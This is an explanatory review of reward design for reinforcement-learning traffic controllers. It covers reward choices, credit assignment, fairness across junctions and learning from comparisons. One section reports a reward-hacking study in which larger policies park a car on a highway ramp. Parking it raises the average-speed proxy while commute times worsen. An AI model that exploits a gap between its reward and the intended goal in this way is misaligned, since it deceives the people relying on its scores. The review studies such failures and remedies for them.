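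Even a complete search for the weights that minimize delay would not settle the last of the four, which keeps green times steady from cycle to cycle. Measurements can show how much delay this steadiness adds, but someone still has to decide how much added delay is acceptable.

### Rewards with a single measure

Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem of weights by using minus the total queue length as the whole reward. Since queues add up to total waiting time, they could derive the average travel time from the average queue:

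$$\bar T=\frac{\tau\,\bar q}{N}+\frac{l}{\mu}$$

Here τ is the length of the period, q̄ the average total queue, N the number of vehicles, l the length of the road and μ the speed of unobstructed traffic. If 20 vehicles pass in 200 seconds and the queue averages 3, each vehicle waits 30 seconds on average. The signal cannot affect the second part of the formula, so minimising the queue also minimises travel time. The derivation ignores discounting and treats every vehicle as either stationary or moving at full speed.

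In a simulation with steady traffic at one junction, rewarding short queues alone led to an average travel time of 31.7 seconds, compared with 105.6 seconds for rewarding low delay alone and 40.0 seconds for combining the two. The combination did worse than queue length alone even though the researchers had chosen its weights by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out data. In principle it should do at least as well, because setting the weight on delay to zero gives the queue reward. The gap must therefore come from the search for weights or from training, so it is not evidence about which goals a weighted sum can express.

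On recorded traffic from 12 junctions in three cities, the controller with the simple reward had the shortest travel times at every junction. At one junction in Los Angeles, the travel time was 42 seconds, compared with 90 for IntelliLight, whose reward combined several measures. The controllers also received different descriptions of the traffic, though, so only the experiment with steady traffic isolates the effect of the reward.

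These results show that extra reward terms can do harm when travel time is the only goal. The comparison didn't score fuel use or sharp braking, so it doesn't establish that queue length is enough for a city that also wants to limit them.

Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared a wider range of single measures. They modelled a four-way junction in Greater Manchester and calibrated the model with three and a half months of sensor data. For each reward they trained ten controllers, kept the best, and measured how long vehicles spent stopped under three levels of demand. The highest level was slightly more than the junction could serve.

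| Reward | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | **6.1 s** | **8.2 s** | **14.3 s** |
| Queue length | 6.6 s | 9.0 s | 16.2 s |
| Time lost to stopping or slow driving | 6.8 s | 9.2 s | 15.8 s |
| Time spent stopped | 6.6 s | 11.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Vehicles passing the junction | 28.0 s | 51.2 s | 55.7 s |
| No learning (conventional sensor-based control) | 8.7 s | 14.8 s | 27.9 s |

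The reward based on average speed ranked first at every demand level, but the order of the others changed. The reward based on time lost rose from tenth place at low demand to third at high demand. A city that tested rewards only in light traffic could therefore pick a poor one for rush hour.

The result for stopped time is the most surprising. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used stopped time to score the controllers, yet rewarding it directly produced waits almost twice as long at high demand as rewarding speed. They suggest that stopped time depends on earlier steps, whereas speeds and queues describe the present and suit a Markov reward better. They add that a penalty for stopping doesn't count cars that crawl forward in congestion. Discounting may also have contributed, because the discount factor was 0.8 and the controller could extend a green by 0.6 seconds at a time, so a reward ten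 extensions ahead counted only about a tenth as much as an immediate one.

A reward has to guide training as well as define the goal, so one that matches exactly what the city wants may produce worse behaviour than one that doesn't. Hand-written rewards are therefore harder to get right, and a poor result is only weak evidence that the goal was wrong. The differences between the leading rewards in Manchester are small, and each reward's result comes from one selected controller. The gap between the speed and stopped-time rewards at high demand is much larger.

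A single measure is harder to defend when a junction serves different kinds of user. The Manchester comparison left out pedestrians, but a follow-up, *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020), included their waiting times and flows. *Intelligent Traffic Light Control Using Distributed Multi-agent Q Learning* (2017) had already given pedestrian queues their own weight, alongside two kinds of vehicle queue. Any total that covers both groups weighs a pedestrian's minute against a driver's, even if it counts them equally.

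### The car that stopped on the ramp

Average speed was the best reward in Manchester, but it failed badly on a simulated highway. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. A learned policy controlled the acceleration of the automated cars, while the others followed a standard model of human driving. The true objective was to keep commute times short and accelerations small, but for training the researchers replaced commute time with average speed. A substitute that is easier to measure or optimise than the real goal is called a *proxy*.

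Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks learned to stop the automated car on the ramp and leave it there. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down for it, so average speed rose, but average commute time also rose because the people in the stopped car never arrived. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the policy scores well on the written reward by exploiting a gap between it and the intended goal.

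A made-up example shows how average speed can improve while average travel time gets worse. Nineteen cars are on a three-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all twenty drive at 27 metres per second and take 111 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the others drive at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. Average speed rises from 27 to 28.5 metres per second, even with the stationary car included. But if that car is stuck for 3,000 seconds, average travel time rises from 111 seconds to 245. Speed cannot fall below zero, so one stopped car can lower average speed only by a limited amount, but it can raise average travel time without limit.

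This may also explain why the same measure worked in Manchester. The side roads there carried a lot of traffic, so holding that traffic at red would have added many stationary cars to the average. On the highway, the cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those on the ramp.

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flawed reward:

- *Misweighting*: the reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, for example too small a penalty on acceleration.
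- *Ontological misspecification*: the reward uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- *Scope misspecification*: the reward covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

One study tested nine flawed rewards in four settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Larger networks lowered the true reward in five cases. These were three of the four ontological errors, which reward the wrong quantity, the only scope error, and one of the four misweightings, a penalty on lane changes that was too small. This suggests that choosing the wrong quantity is more dangerous than choosing a slightly wrong weight, but nine cases are few, and the researchers decided how large to make each error. Misweighting also caused harm in the Atari game,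 where longer training on a reward with too small a penalty for jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

In four of the five harmful cases, the decline was abrupt. Once the network passed a certain size, the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. A designer who tests a reward only on a small network may therefore miss the problem. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration also reduced the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

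The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far their actions departed from those of a trusted policy. For the average-speed proxy, the three detectors gave a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one between 53% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The highway case is poor evidence that scalar rewards are inadequate, because the true objective was also a scalar, a weighted combination of commute time and acceleration. The experiment could only show that one scalar is a bad substitute for another. The comparisons by Zheng and colleagues and Cabrejas Egea and colleagues have the same limit, since they score every controller by average time. However, Pan and colleagues could measure the damage only because they had written down the true objective. A city with only the proxy would see average speed improve and might not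 learn about the problem on the ramp until drivers complained.

Correcting the proxy would also not satisfy everybody, because people could still disagree about fairness, which a better measure of efficiency cannot resolve. In the made-up example, keeping the ramp car waiting saves the other nineteen drivers about eleven seconds each, or 211 seconds in total. Minimising average commute time would therefore still favour holding the ramp driver back for up to three and a half minutes.

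### Proxies that work until training exploits them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that average speed was an understandable choice of reward. Designers usually picture ordinary behaviour when they write a reward, and in ordinary traffic higher speeds do go with shorter commutes. In the same highway simulation, the researchers found that average speed and commute time tracked each other well when the automated cars drove like people, but the link broke down once training had optimised average speed. Pan and colleagues had earlier found a negative correlation between the proxy and the true reward across policies from their own training runs. Whether a proxy is good therefore depends on the behaviour used to test it.

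Laidlaw and colleagues define a reward as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under some *base policy*, such as human-like driving. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that makes the true return lower than the base policy's. This definition excludes rewards unrelated to the goal, and it doesn't count a policy as hacking merely because it is suboptimal.

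Their remedy keeps the proxy but subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy. The penalty uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each action in each state, written μ for the new policy and μ₀ for the base policy:

$$\chi^2(\mu,\mu_0)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1$$

In a simplified case, a car is either standing on the ramp or moving. If human-like driving leaves it standing 1% of the time, a policy that raises this to 2% has a χ² of about 0.01, while one that raises it to 50% has a χ² of about 24. The penalty therefore leaves room for small improvements but heavily penalizes a policy that keeps the car permanently parked.

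Developers of language models commonly compare only the actions that policies take in each state, which can miss a large change in the states they reach. Braking slightly harder at each step may look harmless but leave the car in a completely different place. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising the proxy with their penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a proxy more strongly correlated with the true reward needs a weaker penalty. In traffic, pandemic, insulin and language-model experiments, the penalty prevented reward hacking and let the policy improve on the base policy. Penalties on actions alone were hard to tune in some of these settings.

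This supports the view that many failures come from flawed rewards and unrestrained optimisation, since the repaired objective is still a single number. But penalising departures from existing behaviour also preserves some of its faults. If the current signals serve a side street poorly, the penalty discourages fixing that.

The same reasoning applies to rewards learned from people's comparisons. A learned reward can be accurate for the kind of behaviour people compared and still be a proxy, so a controller that optimises it may move to behaviour that nobody has judged.

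## Network-level quality and local rewards

Most hand-written rewards for traffic signals score one junction at a time, although the city's goal is to improve traffic across the whole network. Training every controller on a network-wide score matches that goal more closely but slows learning and requires more communication. Designers therefore usually give each controller a local reward and treat the sum of these rewards as the network's score. That sum can miss qualities such as fairness between distant junctions.

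### Why networks use local rewards

The usual goal for a network of traffic signals is a short average travel time. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) argues against using travel time directly as a reward because a controller cannot observe it when it has to act, and because it is hard to attribute to one controller's action. A car that crosses junction 1 now may finish its trip ten minutes later, after four other signals have delayed it. The queue at junction 1, however, changes within seconds, and local sensors can measure it.

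A purely local reward lets a controller improve its score by moving its queue to a neighbouring junction. *CoordLight* (2026) discourages this by counting queues on the lanes leaving a junction as well as those entering it, since the lanes leaving one junction enter the next. The semi-centralised design instead mixes each junction's own reward with a reward for its region, with weights that can vary by region.

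*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes the choice between local and global rewards as a dilemma. A global reward encourages cooperation, but it includes every agent's results, so each agent has trouble telling what its own action contributed. This is the *credit assignment* problem. Suppose the queue at each of 100 junctions fluctuates independently by about 5 vehicles. The total then fluctuates by about 50, which hides the effect of one controller shortening its queue by 2. Local rewards avoid this noise and often make learning faster, but agents may settle into behaviour that is bad for the team.

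Their compromise is based on how long an effect takes to spread. If effects travel one junction per step, junction 3's current action cannot affect the queue at junction 1 until two steps later. Junction 1's rewards before then are only noise for junction 3, so the method leaves them out when training junction 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, their bound on the data needed for training falls by about 15% for a row of five junctions and 83% for a row of a hundred.

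Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, ask how many neighbours' rewards an agent should add to its own. An agent that adds too few ignores some of its effects on others, but adding too many introduces noise. They simulated 20 agents in a ring, where each reward depended on agents up to four places away. The estimates used for training were most accurate when agents added rewards from neighbours up to about that distance.

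### Dividing the credit

A *difference reward* pays an agent for what it adds to the team's score. Mannion, Duggan and Howley, in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, define it as

$$D_i=G(\text{all agents})-G(\text{all agents except } i)$$

where G is the team's score. In place of removing agent i, the designer can assume that it takes some default action.

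Suppose new timings at two junctions save 10 minutes of delay together, while either one alone saves 4. Each junction's difference reward is 10 − 4 = 6, so the two rewards add up to 12, more than the 10 minutes saved. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that difference rewards count the benefit of cooperation more than once. Shapley values avoid this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. Each junction contributes 4 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so each gets 5. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the team's score for every subset of agents, which means 32 scores for five junctions and over a million for twenty. Researchers therefore usually estimate them from samples.

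Double counting matters if a method treats the credits as shares of the team's return, but it need not mislead an agent choosing between its own actions. Mannion and colleagues prove that in any given state, difference rewards rank an agent's actions in the same order as the team's score, for each objective separately. The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's current action, so it cannot change the order. However, the proof covers only a single step. A signal's current action affects its neighbours' queues later, so it can change the terms subtracted at later steps.

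### What adding up assumes

Credit assignment takes the team's score as given. If that score is a sum of local rewards, the sum also has to represent what people want from the network. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, state the conditions for this unusually clearly. Their method gives each agent its own judge, who compares pairs of behaviours by how well that agent played its part. It learns a local reward from each judge's choices and trains the team on the sum. Their guarantee relies on these assumptions, among others:

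- A judge prefers a change in its agent's policy exactly when the change improves the team's true return.
- The team's true reward at each step depends only on the local rewards.
- When a change raises one agent's local return, the other agents together lose less than that agent gains.

Under these assumptions, a joint policy that maximises the sum is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can improve the team's return by changing its policy alone. However, a Nash equilibrium is not always the best joint policy. If two junctions score 5 when both use timing A, 10 when both use timing B and 0 when their timings differ, both using A is also an equilibrium.

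On three simulated tasks, the method did about as well as an established algorithm trained on the true reward, although it was slightly worse on one. The judges were scoring rules the researchers wrote for each role, so we can't tell from the results whether human judges would satisfy the assumptions.

### Five junctions in a row

Fairness across a network can break these assumptions. Consider the average waits, in seconds, under two plans for the five-junction road:

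| | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Junction 4 | Junction 5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait under plan P | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Wait under plan Q | 48 | 28 | 48 | 28 | 48 | 20 |

Both plans average 40 seconds, so the average wait cannot separate them. Across the whole road, Q is more even, and its longest wait is 12 seconds shorter. Now suppose a judge at each junction sees only the 1-hop neighbourhood and compares the gap between its longest and shortest waits:

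| | Around 1 | Around 2 | Around 3 | Around 4 | Around 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under plan P | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Gap under plan Q | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The judges at junctions 1 and 5 prefer P, and the other three are indifferent. No judge prefers Q, so any rule that respects unanimous judgements selects P, the less fair plan. Under P, waits rise gradually along the road, so neighbouring junctions have similar waits even though the waits at the two ends differ greatly.

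The five neighbourhood gaps do not contain enough information to calculate the range across the road, whatever formula is used. A third plan, with waits of 42, 32, 52, 32 and 42 seconds, also averages 40 seconds and has the same neighbourhood gaps as P, but its range is only 20 seconds. The second assumption of Mu and colleagues is therefore false if each local reward measures its neighbourhood's gap and the team's goal is a small range across the road.

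The sum of local rewards can still favour Q if the rewards penalise the square of each junction's wait instead of the gaps between neighbours. The squares of the five waits add up to 9,000 under P and 8,480 under Q, and each junction can calculate its own without communicating. This works because the squares depend on the length of each wait, while the gaps record only differences between neighbours. A training reward based on these squares would also need a record of past waits, as the reward that squared a driver's delay did.

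Other research uses the same idea. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the alpha-fair formula to each agent's expected return, adds the results, and shows how to split the training signal between agents. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) allows non-linear local goals but still averages them to score the network. Neither form directly covers the range or the longest wait, which can't be calculated by adding up values from each junction.

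### Wider views of the network

One remedy is to widen the neighbourhoods. With 2-hop neighbourhoods, the gaps under P become 20, 30, 40, 30 and 20, while those under Q remain 20. Q now has the smaller gap in three neighbourhoods and the same gap in the other two. But the problem returns on a longer road. If waits rise from 20 to 60 seconds in steps of 5 over nine junctions, no 2-hop neighbourhood has a gap above 20, although the range is still 40. Wider neighbourhoods also require more communication and add noise to training. Zhao and Li advise matching the neighbourhood to the agents that affect each other, but that doesn't avoid these drawbacks, because a network-wide fairness goal makes every junction relevant to every other.

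Controllers can instead share a single statistic. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents estimate the network's average by repeatedly exchanging estimates with their neighbours. On the five-junction road, each controller would start with its own wait and then, in each round, add a third of the difference between each neighbour's estimate and its own. After one round under P, the estimates are 23.3, 30, 40, 50 and 56.7. All five are within a second of the average, 40, after 22 rounds, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the road's length.

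*DECAF* (2025) uses fairness rewards that each agent can predict from its own result and the average. Here, the junctions' differences from the 40-second average add up to 60 seconds under P and 48 under Q, so Q is fairer by this measure. The controllers have to add these differences rather than vote, because junctions 2, 3 and 4 are each closer to the average under P and would outvote the other two.

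A shared average does not ensure an efficient system. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes the 2019 method on this point. That method measures inequality as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Jain's index equals one divided by the sum of one and the square of that ratio, so neither measure reflects how long the waits are overall.

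If the city cares about the range itself, each controller can pass on the longest and shortest waits it has measured or received. After four rounds, every controller has the range. But a reward based on the range gives most controllers little guidance. Under P, removing junction 2, 3 or 4 from the calculation leaves the range unchanged, so their difference rewards are zero.

A central evaluator can calculate any of these measures exactly, but it must collect data from the whole network, and its single score brings back the credit-assignment problem. A human evaluator also has difficulty following many agents at once, which is why Mu and colleagues use a separate judge for each agent.

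Designers can reduce the communication needed by using the evaluator only during training. A simulator already has every junction's data, so training can use a network-wide score to produce controllers that later act on local information. These controllers could learn to correct an imbalance that occurs every morning, but they could not respond to an unusual one that their local data doesn't show.

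### Should all agents share one trade-off?

These remedies apply the same definition of a good result to every controller. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a team may do better if its members weigh the objectives differently. In their example, two self-driving cars meet at a crossing without signals. If both give strong priority to speed, they may collide, and if both give strong priority to safety, they may both wait. It is better for one to prioritise speed and the other safety.

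Their method learns these weights. Each agent receives a team reward, typically for completing the task, and separate guiding rewards for objectives such as progress and safety. A small neural network called a planner reads the agent's local observation and produces a probability distribution over sets of weights that add up to one. The agent draws a set of weights, and a second network chooses an action based on the observation and the weights. The training signal for this second network is

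$$A_i=A^{\text{team}}+\lambda\,(p_{i,1}A_{i,1}+\cdots+p_{i,K}A_{i,K})$$

Here A^team measures how much better the team did than expected, A_{i,k} does the same for agent i on objective k, and p_{i,k} is the agent's weight on that objective. In the main experiments, λ is 0.1 or 0.2. The planner learns only from the team's result and a small bonus when agents choose different weights.

Wang and colleagues also solve a two-agent example exactly. The best possible team return is −1.5, but with shared weights the agents reach at most −1.5625. Giving the first agent weights of 3/4 and 1/4 and the second agent the reverse achieves −1.5, but swapping the two sets lowers the return to −1.75, below the best result with shared weights.

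This result is weak evidence against scalar rewards. In the same example, agents that ignore the guiding rewards and follow only the team reward also reach −1.5 with the same training rule, so separate weights only undo the harm that the shared guidance caused. Guidance is more useful when the team reward is rare, because agents then get little other information while they learn.

In simulated tasks with a clear definition of success, the method matched or beat the best of three algorithms that used equal weights:

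| Task | Best success rate with equal weights | Success rate with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents cover two landmarks | 80% | **100%** |
| Four predators catch two prey | 91% | **96%** |
| Four drones catch a target | 87% | **94%** |
| StarCraft battle, map 3m | 97% | 97% |
| StarCraft battle, map 2s3z | 97% | **100%** |
| StarCraft battle, map 8m | 80% | **87%** |

Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and some of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The algorithms also differ in ways other than their weights, so Wang and colleagues tried random weights and identical weights within their own method on the landmark task. They concluded that the learned coordination mattered.

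The results were much less favourable in the traffic test, where up to ten self-driving cars at a time tried to cross a simulated junction without signals. In the cooperative version, 69.6% of cars completed their route, compared with 68.6% for a standard algorithm, and almost all the others crashed. Crash rates were high because the cars had no separate collision-avoidance system. In a second version, which pushed the two groups of cars towards different weights, the collision rate fell from 32.1% to 23.3%, but the number of cars getting through per hour also fell, by 29%. This test also replaced the planner with preset weights and a learned adjustment, so it is weak evidence about the full method.

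Wang and colleagues describe a single scalar reward as often inadequate, but their formal goal is to maximise a scalar team return, and they use the vector of objectives only to guide training. Cars from the north and east started with more weight on efficiency, and cars from the south and west with more weight on safety. If the cars from the south and west always gave way, a team reward for completed trips and avoided collisions would not penalise this, so the choice of scalar leaves open whether the cars are treated fairly.

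### Equilibria when preferences differ

Agents with different preferences may never settle on a joint policy. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can depend on whether each agent judges average results or each outcome separately.

In the main example, two players each divide two points between two objectives, and both receive the combined totals. If both put everything on the first objective, they each get (4, 0). If one player does this and the other splits its points evenly, they each get (3, 1). The first player prefers imbalanced totals and scores them by the sum of their squares, while the second prefers balanced totals and scores them by their product.

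If both players judge their average results, there is no Nash equilibrium. The second player can always offset the first player's average choice and bring the average to (2, 2). The first player can then unbalance it by putting all its points on one objective, and the second player will want to offset that in turn.

If the players judge each outcome separately, the game has an equilibrium in which the second player always splits its points evenly and the first tosses a coin to choose which objective gets both of its points. The result is (3, 1) or (1, 3), and either one scores 10 for the first player and 3 for the second. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Rădulescu and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium when players judge outcomes this way. They also prove that the two ways of judging give the same equilibria when both players use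 weighted sums.

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) shows that under non-linear utilities, the two ways of judging may share no equilibrium. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (2023) gives conditions under which an equilibrium exists for average results. A preference for imbalance is also an unusual goal for a traffic signal, so the example proves that instability is possible but not that it is common on roads.

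A shared signal can help agents coordinate even if they want the same things. Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. If both choose at random, using the same equilibrium probabilities, each gets an average payoff of 4.67. If a device recommends a move to each driver and never tells both to drive on, the average rises to 5.25. The two cars at the crossing could use a similar signal or a right-of-way rule, without one having to put more weight on speed than the other.

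Another approach is to let agents learn about each other's preferences. In *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity* (AAAI 2026), Li, Luo and colleagues study agents with private weights. They use *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent, given its beliefs about the others, can gain by changing its policy. They state that such an equilibrium exists if every agent sees the others' weights before acting, or if each agent's weights depend continuously on what it observes.

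They also state that the concept does not apply if agents know only that the others' weights are uniformly random. This is surprising, because game theorists developed Bayesian games for players who know only the probabilities of each other's preferences. When preferences are independent and each player has finitely many actions, such games normally have equilibria. The more modest claim that hidden preferences make learning harder may still be true.

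Li and colleagues tested this in nine simulated environments, training each method ten times. They scored each method by averaging the agents' weighted returns, which again gives a scalar. Agents that saw everyone's weights had a higher mean score than agents that saw only their own in all nine environments, although the scores were close in one (−128.3 and −130.7). Sharing preferences did not reliably beat the other algorithms. In an environment where drones chase a target, it scored 256, compared with 398 for a standard algorithm trained on a scalarised reward.

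Their main method scored highest in every environment. It uses all agents' weights during training, but each agent then acts only on its own observation. It also uses a different network to estimate returns, so its advantage may not come entirely from knowing others' preferences. In these tests, each agent's weights were a fixed function of its observation, which made preferences predictable. This setup would cover a junction that gives buses priority whenever one approaches, but not one whose priorities a city council changes after an election.

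## Learning from comparisons of behaviour

Someone who cannot write down a reward may still be able to tell which of two rush hours went better. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a judge picks the better of two trajectories without scoring either, and an algorithm uses many of these choices to train the controllers. Dai and colleagues recommend this for networks because they doubt that one number can capture the quality of coordination, but their method assumes that every judge has such a number in mind.

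### From choices to a hidden utility

The *Bradley-Terry model* is the usual link between the number and the choice. If a judge's hidden utility is U(x) for trajectory x and U(y) for trajectory y, the chance that the judge picks y is

$$P(y\succ x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(y)-U(x))}}$$

When the two utilities are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance of choosing y rises to 73% if its utility is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2.

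Suppose a judge of the five-junction road cares only about the average queue, added up over two steps with a discount factor of 0.9. If an average of three vehicles wait at each junction in both steps, the utility is −5.7, as calculated earlier. If the average falls to two in the second step, the utility is −4.8. The difference is 0.9, so the judge picks the better record 71% of the time. If another judge has the same priorities but loses twice as much utility for each waiting vehicle, the difference is 1.8 and that judge picks the better record 86% of the time. In this model, judges choose more consistently when their utilities have a larger scale.

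An analyst can use the answers to estimate how much higher the utility of y is than that of the alternative. If 71 of 100 answers favour y, the estimated difference is the natural logarithm of 71/29, or about 0.90. The answers depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same amount to every utility would not change them.

The model also makes testable predictions. If people prefer plan A to plan B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the differences in utility add up, so they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. A figure of 60% would contradict the model. If most people preferred C to A, no hidden utility could explain it, as long as the plan with higher utility is preferred more than half the time.

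### Training on a fitted reward or on the answers

Most methods use the answers to fit a reward. A neural network assigns a reward to each step, and the rewards are added up over each trajectory. Training adjusts the network until the Bradley-Terry predictions from these totals match the judges' choices as closely as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses the fitted reward in place of a hand-written one.

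A Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, causes the same problem here as in the earlier city example. The city wants to favour the main road (M) and the side road (S) once a day each, so it accepts the plans MS and SM but rejects MM and SS. Its judges compare each acceptable plan with each unacceptable one equally often, and choose the acceptable plan 90% of the time. If a Markov reward scores MS above SS, it must score SM below MM by the same amount. The best fit therefore gives all four plans the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however many answers the city collects.

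A network that takes the whole segment as input doesn't have this limit, because its reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network for a robot that moves through crowds.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, list three other risks of fitting a reward: the reward network may overfit the answers, the model of the judges may be wrong, and the trained policy may behave in ways that the comparisons did not cover. Their algorithm skips the fitted reward and adjusts the policy directly from the answers. They designed it for a single controller, and Dai and colleagues extend it to networks.

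### Votes in every neighbourhood

Each update in the method of Dai and colleagues has five steps.

1. Every controller draws a random direction and shifts its policy's parameters slightly that way. Together, the shifted policies form the *perturbed joint policy*.
2. The network runs the current joint policy, resets, and runs the perturbed one. It does this K times, producing K pairs of trajectories.
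3. For each controller and each pair, M judges compare two records, which cover only the controller's k-hop neighbourhood and only the first H steps.
4. The controller turns the share of votes for the perturbed policy into an estimated lead in utility, and averages these leads over the K pairs.
5. It moves its parameters in the random direction if the average lead is positive and the opposite way if it is negative. A larger lead means a larger move.

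The last two steps use the estimate

$$\hat g_i=\frac{v_i}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{\hat p_{i,k}}{1-\hat p_{i,k}}$$

where v_i is the random direction of controller i, μ is the size of the shift, and p̂ is the share of votes for the perturbed policy. Suppose a controller has two parameters, its direction is (1.5, −0.5) and μ is 0.1. If 60% of the votes favour the perturbed policy on every pair, the average lead is 0.405 and the estimated gradient is about (6.1, −2.0). With a step size of 0.1, the parameters change by 0.61 and −0.20.

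All controllers shift at once, so the votes on junction 3's neighbourhood also reflect the shifts at junctions 2 and 4. This adds noise but doesn't bias the estimate, because the shifts are independent and their effects cancel on average. Independent shifts also reduce communication, since the controllers only have to exchange records of states and actions with their neighbours.

The judges' hidden utility is the discounted sum of local rewards over the neighbourhood, divided by the number of controllers in the whole network. The division matches the team objective, but it makes judges' preferences depend on junctions they can't see. Suppose a change improves the discounted total for the three junctions they can see by 2. In a network of five junctions, its lead in utility is 0.4, and 60% of judges should prefer it. In a network of a hundred, the lead is 0.02, and only 50.5% should prefer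 it. Real judges are unlikely to become less certain just because the network is larger. If they don't, the method overestimates the leads, roughly by a constant factor that a smaller step size could offset. Simulated judges who follow the formula would give very noisy answers in a large network, since the share of 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Dai and colleagues prove that the method reaches an *ε-stationary* policy, meaning that the squared gradient of the team objective, averaged over the updates, is at most about ε. Small changes to such a policy bring little improvement, but a very different joint policy might be much better. The number of updates must grow as 1/ε, the number of pairs as 1/ε², and the number of judges slightly faster than 1/ε². The total number of answers therefore grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε requires at least 32 times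 as many answers.

### The grid and predator-prey tests

In the main test, four robots cross a 5 × 5 grid to the same goal. Each robot sees only its own position. The robots communicate in a row, so robot 2 has robots 1 and 3 as neighbours. At each step until it arrives, a robot loses one point plus its distance from the goal, and it gains 10 points on arrival. Its moves go astray 10% of the time, and this rate falls to 2% as its neighbours reach the goal.

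Over five training runs, the method came close to the best possible team return. It did better than direct preference optimisation, an established way to train a policy on comparisons, which Dai and colleagues ran centrally. It also did better than an algorithm that received the true local rewards. The second result must come from differences in the algorithms, their settings or the amount of data, because votes can't contain more information than rewards.

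The test requires little coordination. Each robot does almost as well as possible by heading straight for the goal, which takes at most four steps, and its neighbours affect only how often it slips.

A harder version penalises robots that meet on a square other than the goal. The method again beat both alternatives. However, robots 1 and 3 start on adjacent squares but are not neighbours in the row. The judges for robot 1 see robots 1 and 2, and those for robot 3 see robots 2, 3 and 4. Only the judges for robot 2 see both robots 1 and 3, and their votes change only robot 2's policy. Human judges limited to these records therefore could not teach robots 1 and 3 to avoid each other, whereas simulated votes based on each robot's own reward could, because that reward includes the collision penalty.

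The larger test has 20 predators hunting 10 prey on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. The method achieved a higher team return than the same two alternatives, and it improved with more pairs and wider neighbourhoods. The network is again a row that does not depend on position, so no two of predators 1, 5 and 18 are neighbours even though they start on the same square.

Both tests measure success by a sum of hand-written local rewards. They provide evidence that votes can replace such a sum when the judges' choices follow it. They don't test the qualities that Dai and colleagues consider hard to put into a reward, such as smooth paths and cooperation.

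### Two million answers per update

| | Grid | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 4 | 20 |
| Pairs of trajectories per update | 500 | 100 |
| Judges per pair | 1,000 | 200 |
| Steps per record | 20 | 50 |
| **Answers per update** | **2,000,000** | **400,000** |

If each answer took ten seconds, one update on the grid would take about 5,600 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Dai and colleagues also tried 100 pairs instead of 500, and 200 judges instead of 1,000. Each change reduced performance and still required 400,000 answers per update. Cutting the number of pairs reduced performance more, so a designer who can collect only a limited number of answers should ask fewer people about more pairs.

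Dai and colleagues don't explain how they produced the votes, and they describe no participants, recruitment or instructions. They note that "human preference feedback" can include answers from a pre-trained preference model. Because each update used millions of answers, the votes were almost certainly simulated. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people could judge such records or whether their choices would follow the Bradley-Terry model.

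The method needs many judges because it infers the size of a lead from how much the judges disagree. If every judge picked the better record, each vote would be unanimous and show only which record was better. The formula would then give an infinite lead, so Dai and colleagues limit the vote share to between Δ and 1 − Δ, where Δ depends on the largest possible difference in return.

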